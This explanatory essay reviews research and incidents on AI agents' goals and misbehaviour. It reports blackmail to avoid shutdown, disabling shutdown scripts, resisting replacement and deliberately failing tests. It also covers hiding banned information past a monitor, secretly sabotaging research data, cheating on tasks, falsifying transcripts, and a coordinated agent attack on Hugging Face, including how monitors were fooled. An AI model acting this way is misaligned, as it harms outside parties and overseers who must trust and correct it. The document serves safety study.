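A more practical reason for optimism is that people may be able to read an agent's goals. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini point out that an agent built around a language model can keep its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Users can state a goal in words instead of designing a reward for it, and can check or edit the goal later. This was a good description of agents in 2023, when developers mostly wrapped an existing chat model in extra code. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning to act as agents, which could give a model tendencies that are not written down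 in its memory. The sentences can also be misleading, as an experiment with loan applications has shown.

### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

That experiment comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, which proposes a training method for agents that do long tasks without learning long plans that nobody understands. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two methods strengthen an action according to different totals:

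ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + all the later rewards that follow

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how much the action is likely to help with the rest of the task, without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see how that step would help.

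Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning a reward for each test the program passes. Suppose also that the overseer slightly prefers thorough tests.

| First step | Reward and approval now | Later reward | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Very simple tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

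Ordinary training favours the simple tests because they make the next step easy. MONA favours the thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a real version of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

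In the loan experiment, the model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. It almost never set off the monitor, and it made more correct decisions than it could have without knowing nationality. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing it. The ordinary model's summaries were fully readable but still conveyed nationality without alerting the monitor, so readable text is a weaker safeguard than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped.

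The third experiment bears most directly on planning horizons. An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. An agent that first blocked the camera could push in two boxes and score twice. When the approval was accurate, agents trained to look one step ahead did what the researchers intended, while agents trained with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well.

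MONA may work less well with real overseers, who make mistakes. In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports that in the original experiment's data, a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while one trained with MONA and ideal approval did the intended task in 99.9%. When Heath replaced the ideal approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best agent never blocked the camera but did the task in only 11.9% of runs. Too little training may be the main reason for the poor result, since Heath's agents had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

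Even with a good overseer, an agent trained with MONA won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer judging the move beforehand would probably have rated it poorly. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues advised in January 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time, since developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems. The best agents then had time horizons of about an hour or less.

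The method also leaves several gaps. An agent can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer to win approval. The approval also must not depend on results. When the researchers based it on how a fixed copy of the model went on to decide the loan, the hidden nationality signal returned.

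Finally, MONA shortens the horizon over which training rewards an agent, but the agent may still plan further ahead. Language models, for example, learn to predict text one small piece at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a strong "character" might pursue long schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. MONA therefore deals with rewards at the end of long tasks, but not goals a model picks up elsewhere.

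### Scientist AI: a predictor with no goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prefer that the most capable systems not be agents. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very limited means of acting and no goals.

In this design, a world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Theories count for more if they fit the data well and are simple. If two theories are equally good, and an action has a 20% chance of killing someone according to one and no chance according to the other, the system should answer 10%. A system that relied on only one theory might choose the wrong one and rate the action as safe.

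Such a predictor could help scientists choose experiments, or check an agent's proposed actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and separate controls would allow or block the installation.

In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio leads to develop the design, released a formal argument for its safety. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two safeguards against hidden goals. The first is to label the training data to distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". The predictor then has to explain why people say things, including things that express their own goals, instead of learning to talk like them. The second is never to adjust the predictor based on the effects of its predictions. It can forecast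 that a prediction would start a bank run, but training never rewards it for starting or preventing one.

Software around the predictor then blocks any answer or action that would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by more than a fixed amount. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). Doubling a harm's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69. Small increases could add up over a long job. If an agent took 100 actions that each added 0.05, and the increases summed, the probability of harm would rise from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues accept that limiting each action doesn't by itself limit the whole sequence, and they leave that problem to the designers of particular systems.

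Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by how large their errors are, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. The paper's example is a chatbot that seriously harms 100 users over 100 messages each, while the predictor wrongly approves all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a share of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. But a single false belief about what harms people could cause thousands of these errors together. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and nobody has calculated R without that assumption. The paper also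 gives no complete method for labelling the data and leaves most practical testing for later.

One objection is that users would turn the predictor into an agent, and the 2025 proposal explains how. A program could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and include the result in the next question. The combined system would have a goal and whatever planning horizon the user chose, even though the predictor would still have no goals. If gaining power were the best way to maximize a company's profits over ten years, an honest predictor would describe how to gain it.

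This would still be an improvement in one respect, because people could find the goal written in the program. The developer could also use a second copy of the predictor to block dangerous requests, as long as users couldn't remove it. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that technical measures alone can't prevent such misuse, and they also called for laws and treaties. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor.

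### Would people settle for tools?

The engineer K. Eric Drexler offered another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could reach superhuman ability in every field as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a chip and another check the design. Services would also develop new services, so rapid progress wouldn't require a single self-improving agent.

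The writer Gwern Branwen had already given two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools anyway, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). First, a tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice. If a job had 200 steps that each took an AI system ten seconds, an agent would finish in 33 minutes. If a person also spent two minutes approving each step, the job would take over seven hours. Second, a system that chooses its own actions can also choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power, which should make it more intelligent as well as faster.

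So far, developers have competed to build agents that need less supervision, much as Gwern predicted. But this is evidence about how long agents run unattended and how much they can do, and only weak evidence about their planning horizons. A company can prefer an agent that finishes a job alone without wanting it to have goals for what happens afterward.

Drexler's picture has also proved partly right. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem divided the work much as a collection of services might. Still, someone or something has to divide a large project into pieces and decide what to do when one fails. The services can keep short-term goals if people do that work, but if companies hand it to an AI system to save time, that system will need to plan for the whole project.

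### Catastrophe without a single agent

Carlsmith's argument puts advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness in one system, but they could be spread across people and machines. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no objectives of its own, and the people behind it supplied the strategy. A small group could likewise do the planning while an AI system with no goals did the work of thousands of specialists.

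It may be accurate to describe the group and its AI system as a single agent, to which the original argument still applies, but the remedy differs. Aligning the system with its users wouldn't help when the users are the problem, whereas restricting their access or arresting them might. People also limit the scale of such a plan, because they have to communicate and can direct only so many systems at once.

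A catastrophe could also happen without anyone intending it. Ngo and colleagues describe companies and governments gradually giving up control to AI systems because competition rewards efficiency. A lender that has people review every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may face the same pressure from a rival. Each system could have a narrow goal that lasts only until the end of the working day. Switching off any one of them would be easy, but switching off thousands could be ruinous once an economy depended on them. Training them with MONA might not prevent this, because each step could look sensible to the overseer who approved it.

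## Does greater capability make a faulty goal more harmful?

Training or careless instructions can leave an agent with a goal slightly different from what people want. A more capable agent will pursue that goal more effectively, and in simple mathematical models this makes the outcome worse. Experiments with real AI models give a less clear answer. Greater capability increases the damage an agent could do, but how likely it is to do harm depends heavily on its training. Several newer models misbehave less than older ones, though cheating remains common on long, hard tasks.

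### When a system optimizes half of what people want

A hypothetical news site has 10 units of effort to divide between attracting readers (x) and checking facts (y), so x + y = 10. Its value to people is ln x + ln y. The logarithms make the first units of each matter most, so a site that neglects either one is worth very little. The owners hand the work to an AI system but score it on x alone.

| Split (x, y) | System's score | Value to people |
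|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8, 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9, 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99, 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

If the site starts at (2, 8), a weak system improves it by shifting a little effort toward readers. A stronger system keeps going past the balanced split, and from there every gain in its score makes the site worse. The last step in the table raises the score by less than 1% but does slightly more damage than the step before it.

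The news site is a small case of a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They assume that:

- People want more of several things, but the system's score counts only some of them.
- Resources are limited, so pushing one thing to its maximum leaves less for the others.
- The score never changes.
- The system eventually drives its score as high as it can go.

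If such a system settles on a final state, everything its score leaves out ends up at the lowest possible level. The resulting losses can grow without limit only if those things can fall far enough and a surplus of what the score counts can't make up for them. If the site's value were simply x + y, every split would be worth 10 and the faulty score would do no harm. If the law required y to be at least 1, the value could never fall below 2.20.

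Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommendation system whose users and designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the designers include in the score, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

People can avoid this by regularly updating the system's score. In the model, these updates can leave people better off even if the system does the worst that its current score allows. How far the system gets between updates depends on how capable it is and how long it runs unattended. An agent that works fast and alone for a week may reach the outcome at the bottom of the table before anyone checks on it.

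Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found early evidence of this pattern in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), where they trained agents of differing capability on flawed rewards in several simulations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse by the intended measure, sometimes with a sudden drop as capability increased. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, small agents let cars merge smoothly onto a motorway. Larger agents learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which tests of the smaller agents would not have revealed. This kept the motorway fast but made journeys longer.

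Unlike these agents, language models learn from human writing that people care about accuracy as well as readership, and a more capable model should understand this better. But a model that understands what people want may not act on it, so researchers have tested what models do when pursuing a goal would cause harm.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known tests come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the agent read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the agent down and replace it. When the agent also had a goal that the replacement threatened, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.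 Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

The researchers designed the scenarios so that harm was the only way to protect the goal or avoid replacement. The rates therefore don't estimate how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary work. Protecting a task also doesn't fully explain the blackmail, because most models still resorted to it when they had no particular goal and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities. Some wrote that they distrusted this description of the replacement, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical.

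When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was an evaluation. If the statement caused the difference, tests that a model recognizes could badly understate what it would do in real use. But the researchers didn't control which runs fell into which group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

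### Training can matter more than capability

Anthropic later looked for the cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so when the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, including science fiction about disobedient machines. In one related test, the model misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

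University of California researchers found that models sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown, Fortune (2026) reported. The researchers thought this behaviour might have a similar origin, with the models imitating how people protect those they care about.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried different kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations lowered the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which an AI advised people about their ethical dilemmas but never faced one itself, worked at least as well.

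By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. This is a large improvement while capability rose quickly, but the score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios much like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was built without it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test can hide a wider problem without fixing it.

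Other developers' models have also improved on the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models refused or hedged in a repeat of the blackmail and document-leaking tests, and it calls for harder, less public scenarios.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for such scenarios. In one scenario, an AI company's research agent had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, but the project lead overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's data with zeros, let the training finish and reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly. The table shows how often several models interfered, out of 20 runs each.

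| Model | Interfered secretly | Interfered and told the team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |

Twenty runs per model are too few to rank the models, and the researchers had refined the scenario on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular. Still, successive Claude models show no steady trend in either direction, which is what we would expect if changes in training outweighed the effect of capability.

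### Tests of resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of easy maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the computer down. The model could ask anyway and leave its task unfinished, or it could tamper with the script. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had one.

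Researchers at Google DeepMind blamed unclear instructions. The models had orders to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, but the instructions didn't specify which came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, even when warned that it would be wiped and replaced. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown and in none with DeepMind's clearer wording. Palisade found that its stronger instructions reduced resistance in most models but didn't always end it.

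The dispute is narrower than it looks, because Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance to shutdown mainly to unfinished tasks rather than a drive to survive. This is only partly reassuring, since the argument that agents will seek power requires only a goal that shutdown would interrupt, not a survival instinct. It is more encouraging that a clear instruction can override the resistance. However, an instruction might not override a goal that a model had acquired in training, and these experiments didn't test such a goal.

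A sudden shutdown warning during a maths quiz is also an odd situation. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) developed *ShutdownMod*, which inserts a stop request into a recording of almost any agent's work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models, using two sets of programming tasks and a collection of real developers' sessions. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests in any setting.

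Without the signature check, agents ignored far more stop requests. They had some reason to, since an attacker can plant a false one in a file. The researchers also tested this by hiding false requests in data that the agents read. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Ignored a request it could verify | Ignored one it could not verify | Obeyed a planted request |
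|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Models that readily stopped for a genuine request also tended to stop for a false one. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be suspicion, and giving models a way to verify requests can remove most of it. But suspicion doesn't explain every case, because some agents confirmed the request's signature and carried on anyway, often saying that they wanted to finish their work.

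The evidence is mixed on whether agents resist more as they invest more work in a task. On one set of programming tasks, the refusal rate rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell, and in the developers' sessions it showed no clear pattern. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request would count as fully compliant.

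### Decisions about the agent itself

Decisions other than shutdown could also put an agent's continued operation in conflict with its user's interests. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person let the agent decide, for example, whether to accept monitoring, hand work to a replacement or report its own fault. The agents showed what the researchers call self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those cases the user did not get the outcome they needed. The rate of self-preservation was highest, at 69%, when agents had to give up access or computing power. This matches the prediction that resources are useful for many goals.

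The rates differed greatly between models and did not rise with capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, 64%, while the newer Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but the larger Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest. The rates partly reflect a broad definition of delay. In 43% of its cases, Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person, which Zhang and colleagues count as delay but many users might prefer.

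Varying who would be harmed gave clearer evidence about the agents' motives. Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, and in 5% when it would not. Concern for other people could have a similar effect. A programming agent resisted uninstalling itself and deleting its memory in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

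Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted control at a rate of 64% when Zhang and colleagues tested it in scenarios chosen for their strong pressure to resist. When Biyani and colleagues interrupted it during ordinary programming, the rate was no more than 1.1% if it could verify the request. A percentage for how often a model resists control therefore means little without a description of the test.

The agents' messages were also an unreliable record of their actions. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did. In another 9%, it claimed to have taken a step it hadn't taken. Some of these failures may be incompetence rather than deceit, but a user who read only the conversation would miss them either way.

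### Cheating on long tasks

Agents can also misbehave in ordinary work, when nobody is threatening to replace them. METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), summarized in its *Progress Report* (2026), drew on unusual access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations and relied more on what agents did in difficult tasks and real use.

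On tasks that take people eight hours or more, at least 16% of the runs that seemed successful involved cheating. An agent that appeared to complete half of these tasks would really have completed at most 42% of them. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter, describes some of the methods. One agent built an exploit that erased itself after running, and another faked a screenshot of a web application as proof that it had finished. A third accidentally saw the right answer to a question, then widened the error range on its estimate so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously exact.

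Longer tasks can increase the share of an agent's apparent successes that come from cheating, even if its willingness to cheat stays the same. Suppose an agent cheats successfully on one in ten of the tasks it can't solve honestly. If it can solve 90% of short tasks, about 1% of its apparent successes are false. If it can solve only 35% of long tasks, about 16% are. These figures are invented, but they suggest how longer tasks could offset gains in capability. A better agent has less need to cheat on any given task, but if people respond by giving it harder tasks, the share of false successes may not fall.

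METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. The cases come from METR's own tests, developers' reports and companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

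The list can't show whether newer models behave worse, because its counts depend on how much each company looks for and discloses. It contains 13 incidents from Claude Mythos Preview, seven from Claude Opus 4.7 and one from Claude Opus 4.6, all from Anthropic's published reports. METR notes that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. It also said, before the UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026, that it knew of no agent taking extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The cheating resembles the news site's problem more than an attempt to gain control, because the agents pursued a passing score and neglected the work the score was supposed to measure.

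### How much do recognizable tests distort the results?

A model that recognizes a test might behave better to pass it, or behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The 2025 blackmail results suggest that models behave better, but later evidence is less consistent. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models with readable reasoning identified almost every run as a test in that reasoning and still resisted.

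In the research sabotage experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in seven of the 12 runs where it wrote that the scenario might be a test, and in four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues consider these too few runs to tell whether suspicion affected its behaviour. They also can't rule out that the model recognized tests without writing it down.

Building tests from real work is one way to reduce the problem. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript was an evaluation. Tests built from standard programming tasks averaged about 0.95 or higher. Those built from developers' sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The judges evidently tended to rate any transcript as a likely test, but they couldn't easily distinguish the session-based tests from real use.

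### Willingness and ability

A low rate of harm in a test may mean that a model refused, or just that it never got far enough to choose. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) separate the two in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*:

rate of harmful action = chance of reaching a decision × chance that the decision is harmful

One study tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on conflicts between an assigned goal and a harm. When the model had to discover the conflict by searching a mailbox, it took few harmful actions, mostly because it seldom reached the point of either acting harmfully or refusing. It did less harm the more it had to discover. A more capable model could take harmful actions more often on the same test.

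Suppose a weak agent gets far enough to decide whether to cause harm in 10% of runs and chooses harm in 60% of those, or 6% of all runs. A stronger agent with the same preferences that gets that far in 90% of runs would choose harm in 54% of all runs. Even if better training halved the 60% to 30%, the stronger agent would choose harm in 27% of all runs. Training would have to cut the 60% to about 7% to bring the overall rate back down to 6%.

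Some results for open models fit this pattern. *TrustMI* (2026) reports a blackmail test in which the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 blackmailed in 76% of runs and the 9-billion-parameter version never did. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them is usually more capable. The smaller model may have failed to work out that blackmail was possible, or its training may have affected it differently. But Llama 3.1 never blackmailed anyone, even with 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

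Greater capability might also make an agent more consistent, which would make it more like the single-minded system in the news site example than the erratic agents of the hot-mess experiments. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.1 as worth about 9.3, closer to the gamble's average payoff of 10. Many of the newest models treated even realistic dilemmas as numerical bets and gave little weight to legal or moral limits. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more cautious, which suggests that this trend isn't an inevitable result of scale.

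The damage an agent can do also depends on how well it can avoid being detected and shut down. METR found that agents in early 2026 could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. It judged that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

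A METR researcher tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company by playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. For hard tasks, current models rely on written reasoning, which such monitors could read, so METR thought these models would find it very difficult to do the same. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

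## What have real incidents with long-running agents shown?

In July 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests attacked real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. One incident happened at OpenAI and the other at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The agents seem to have been trying to pass their tests, and people stopped both attacks. The incidents are strong evidence that ordinary cheating can harm outsiders when agents are persistent, numerous and skilled, but much weaker evidence that agents seek power for its own sake.

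### How 1,200 agents came to attack Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

By 26 June, agents in earlier OpenAI experiments were leaving each other messages in an internal system that supplied them with software, and one had gained administrator access to it. On 4 July, the agents used the system so heavily that it failed. OpenAI started a security investigation, paused some of its evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. The company approved a restart on 7 July.

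The new experiments ran tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, breaking into a program through one specified weakness and retrieving a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions told agents to use only that weakness and said they would fail if they used any other. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had a task that was unintentionally impossible.

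About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI calls its highly persistent internal model. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters against hacking switched off for the test.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on a message board that other agents could see. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

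The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags for a perfect score. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts (the records of their work) and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. They therefore spent the following days trying to defeat this check, although, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

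On 9 July, the agent that had started the board gave its notes to a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent assigned work to hundreds of agents. Some of these agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others tried to alter their transcripts or tamper with the grading.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking for data stored there from other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials, and early the next morning it found a way to extract private data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. By the afternoon they were running their own programs on Hugging Face's machines, and by the following morning they had reached private databases and code. About 700 agents took part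 in all.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then the attack had produced little that would help anyone fool a scorer.

### Falsified records

Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96 (about 7%) were false in places, showing the agent taking one action when it had really taken another. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests of the falsification technique, but they could not rule out subtler cases. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

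These percentages apply only to agents that had used the message board or shown signs of taking part in the intrusion, because OpenAI selected the transcripts on that basis. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of all the agents used the board. Many of the others may never have found it, so this low share doesn't show that they all behaved well.

In every case the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned the automated scorer rather than people. But a false record meant for a scorer can also mislead a person. The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it, and this made the investigation much easier. Several agents tried to erase the evidence from their logs, but the investigators found none that succeeded. METR's earlier list of incidents contained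 no case of such erasure either.

### What persistence, numbers and skill added

In ordinary reward hacking, one agent cheats on one task and its user receives a false result. METR had already found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. The OpenAI incident began the same way but ended with a breach of another company.

Persistence gave the agents time to look for unusual solutions. The agent that started the board had discovered seven hours earlier that it could write to the shared system, but only later thought of using it to ask for help. Many agents ran for days. Because they passed on their notes, the project could continue after any one of them stopped, so limiting how long each agent ran didn't limit how long the group kept working.

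Some agents also arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended, which could not improve their own scores. This suggests that agents can act to influence what happens after their own task ends, at least when others ask them to, even if training only rewarded them for the task itself.

Numbers made a rare discovery more likely. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a company's systems. One agent working alone will almost certainly fail, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

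1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

These figures are invented. Copies of one model tend to fail at the same things, so running many of them helps less than the formula implies. The message board increased the benefit, though, because one agent's success was enough for all of them.

A group can also sacrifice some of its members' results. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, sometimes under pressure from others acting as recruiters. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But the agents sometimes came into conflict, and impersonation became enough of a problem that they developed a way to sign their messages.

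The agents' skill increased both the harm each could do and the number that joined the attack. For most of 10 July, they tried to open Hugging Face accounts and asked for access to private datasets, with little success. Less skilled agents might have got no further. Once one agent showed that it could take data from the servers, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

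Nobody has rerun the incident with one of these factors removed, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A fourth factor was the agents' general inclination to help their peers, which developers usually want. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because of this inclination and because they expected the board's research to be useful. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions.

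### How far the investigation can be trusted

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out some earlier and later events. Agents had been using message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

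OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. In a footnote, they admit they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls about editing and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

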